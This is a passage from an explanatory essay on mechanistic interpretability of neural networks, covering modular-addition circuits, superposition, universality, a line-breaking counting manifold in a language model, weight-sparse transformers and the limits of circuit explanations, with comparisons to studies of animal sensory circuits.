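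Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They took trained Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons for one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the Pizza.

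This is good evidence that the two networks begin the same way. It is less clear that they finish the same way, because the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the gap between the numbers in Zhong's Pizza example but only weakly in the Clock example. Even Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side. They treat the disc as a flattened version of that surface, so whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

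The dispute also concerns the original result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these networks use a single, more abstract method. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, that work also found that first-layer neurons add waves from the two numbers, whereas Nanda and colleagues had modelled them as multiplying the waves. Nobody disputes the circles or the frequencies, but researchers still disagree about how the network combines the two numbers, even with complete access to a tiny network and a fully understood task.

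### Theories for larger models

Work on V1 gave researchers a partial theory of what image models should compute, so they knew to expect edge detectors in the early layers. They have much less theory for the later layers.

Language models learn to predict the next token in almost any text, and no theory specifies which intermediate quantities that requires. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to this problem. They find that interpretability researchers have concentrated on the hardware level, with some work on algorithms, and have relatively neglected what the model computes and why. In their example, researchers looking for a deception circuit first need to define what it means for a model to deceive and find a way to tell success from failure.

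### Units without names

An experimenter can recognise a T4 cell by its position, its shape and the genes it switches on, but a unit in a network has no such marks. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. The 512 neurons in the addition network therefore have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalent orderings, and a second training run will almost certainly produce a different one, so researchers have to match units between runs by what they do.

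Superposition makes this harder. It is the storage of more features in a network than it has units, so that single units take part in several features. For example, two units can store three features as the following pairs of activities:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can detect each feature with a weighted sum of the two units. If only feature 1 is present, its sum is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies it correctly. If features 1 and 2 occur together, both their sums fall to 0.5. The scheme works well as long as features rarely coincide, but someone who records the first unit will see it respond to all three.

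Whittington and Dorrell argue that the constraints they use to explain why a network has one circuit rather than another also remove much of this difficulty in brains, because they break the symmetries that make units interchangeable. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and energy use is measured as the average sum of the squared activities. With one neuron per quantity, energy use is 0.67. It would be the same if the neurons instead carried the sum and the difference of the two quantities, each divided by √2. But firing rates can't be negative, so a constant has to be added to the difference to keep it from falling below zero. This raises energy use to 1.17, so the neurons use less energy when each has a clear meaning.

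In Whittington and Dorrell's terms, non-negative activity breaks the symmetry of rotation, energy costs break the symmetry of scale, and short wiring and genetically distinct cell types break the symmetry of order. An artificial network can have the first two constraints, and penalties on large weights are already common in training. But the argument works best when the quantities vary independently and the task is known. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that much more work is needed on vision, where researchers often know neither the algorithm nor the task. In a transformer, the signals passed between layers can be negative, so this argument gives no reason to expect single readable units there.

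Researchers often deal with superposition by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. This may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its MLP layers as with such features, and they traced circuits using those neurons directly.

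### Whether the same parts recur

Universality is the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. He and colleagues list it among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. The best evidence for it comes from image models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described units that respond to curves at particular angles, and found them in several networks with different designs. Nick Cammarata and colleagues later wrote the weights for such detectors by hand, and the handwritten detectors responded much like the learned ones. Curve detectors are a reasonable counterpart of a cell type because researchers can find them again in a new network and know roughly how they work.

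In language models, single neurons recur much less often. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other versions that consistently responded to the same text. Features from sparse autoencoders only partly solve this problem. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders from different random starts on the same activity from one language model, and in one large example only about 30% of the features matched.

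Small networks fall in between. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to other mathematical operations, and found that the networks used a common family of algorithms but varied in the details. Even for modular addition, the frequencies differ from network to network. Someone who has explained one such network knows what to look for in the next, but still has to work out the details. Dhawan's comparison of 50 models of the fly's visual system supports similar caution, even though all 50 had the same wiring.

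### Carving a narrow task out of a broad one

Researchers can test the addition network on every input it will ever receive. They can't do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Instead, they choose a small family of prompts and a simple readout, much as physiologists showed animals moving stripes and measured their turning.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the width is 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word needs 9 including a space. The word does not fit, so the model should start a new line. But the model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths.

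"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" reports that a language model breaking lines in fixed-width text represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve. Individual features respond to particular ranges of this count, much as place cells respond to particular locations. Attention heads rotate the curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two line up when a certain number of characters remain. Other parts of the model combine the resulting estimate of the remaining space with the length of the next word.

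Here researchers had a theory of the task, one variable they could control and a simple readout, even though the model's overall task was very broad. Other groups have found related structures. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with hill-shaped responses to position in open-weight models, and finds that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained only to place line breaks. A counting curve emerged as the network became accurate. Removing the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing harm later, which is consistent with the network having come to depend on it.

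### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to change the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many units as possible while keeping performance good. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar ability.

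One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another whose sign shows whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the matching closing mark.

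A second circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and another applies a threshold. Averaging is a poor way to count, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the complete model make errors by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

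Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that researchers still struggle to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Within that range, even single connections can be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

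### How these circuits do on the four tests

The sparse circuits do best on assignment, because each step belongs to particular units and connections. The line-breaking account assigns steps to features and attention heads, which is coarser but still specific. Many other studies of language models assign steps to parts of a different network. *Circuit Tracing*, an influential method from Anthropic, replaces a model's neuron layers with more readable components trained to imitate them, then traces the computation through this "replacement model". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can mislead. In a toy network whose workings were known, such components reproduced the output but wrongly represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps.

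The most convincing evidence for the bracket circuit is the successful prediction of a specific, surprising failure in the complete model. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the model's count, which they compare to visual illusions.

Gurnee and colleagues also altered the model's internal count, which changed where it broke lines. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, while removing everything else left performance nearly intact. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the right combination of units can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate one. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on English sentences, applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and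 a female name with "when". The model had never learned to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the correct pronoun.

The replication also pruned a model on sentences about a man and a woman, where the task was to choose a pronoun for the person mentioned first. When both people were the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. They had apparently kept a shortcut of choosing the pronoun that didn't match the person mentioned second. The replication set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which may give more faithful circuits. This criticism also applies less to the bracket circuit, because its predictions held without any pruning.

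### One network, many explanations

Exclusion is the hardest test for these studies, as it was for the animal circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how far common methods can narrow down the explanation of a single network. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output, so they could check every possible circuit.

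They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. Each could be interpreted consistently as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also worked in the other direction, from two algorithms to places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when altered. One algorithm checked for "either input, but not both", and the other for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

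The simulated lobster circuits showed that different circuits can produce the same rhythm. The problem here is different because a single network, whose parts are all known, has many circuit interpretations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues counted 3,209 valid circuits.

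The number of explanations fell as a network had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. This qualifies the case for narrow tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so many explanations pass every test, and a broader task can rule some of them out. Researchers may do best to start with a narrow task and then test their explanation on a broader one.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. That is reasonable for the cases already tested, but two explanations whose predictions match on those cases can differ on new ones, as the pruned pronoun circuits did. Their criteria are weaker than the four tests combined, since a circuit that works alone need not be the one the complete network uses. Nobody has shown how many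 explanations would pass stricter tests in a large model.

### Whether the sensory cases are a fair precedent

Researchers explained the six circuits with much poorer tools than those available for trained networks, which supports the comparison. They waited decades for methods that could record from a T4 cell, whereas they can record from a network's units immediately. Work on line breaking and bracket counting shows that researchers can isolate and explain at least some of a language model's computations in much the same way. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same small circuits recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes. If so, an explanation from a readable model could guide the search for circuits in a less readable one, as work on *Eigenmannia* guided work on *Gymnarchus*.

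The objection is that better access does not supply the other conditions. The fly's motion circuit always does the same job, and its cell types recur in every fly. A language model uses the same units for code, poetry and arithmetic, and most of its neurons do not recur even in copies trained on the same data. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

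The comparison seems fair for a computation that someone can specify in advance, such as counting characters, but it is much weaker for the behaviours that matter most for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow set of examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. That would narrow the inputs without providing a theory of the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues could check their circuit against a formula for the right answer, but nobody has a comparable formula for deception.
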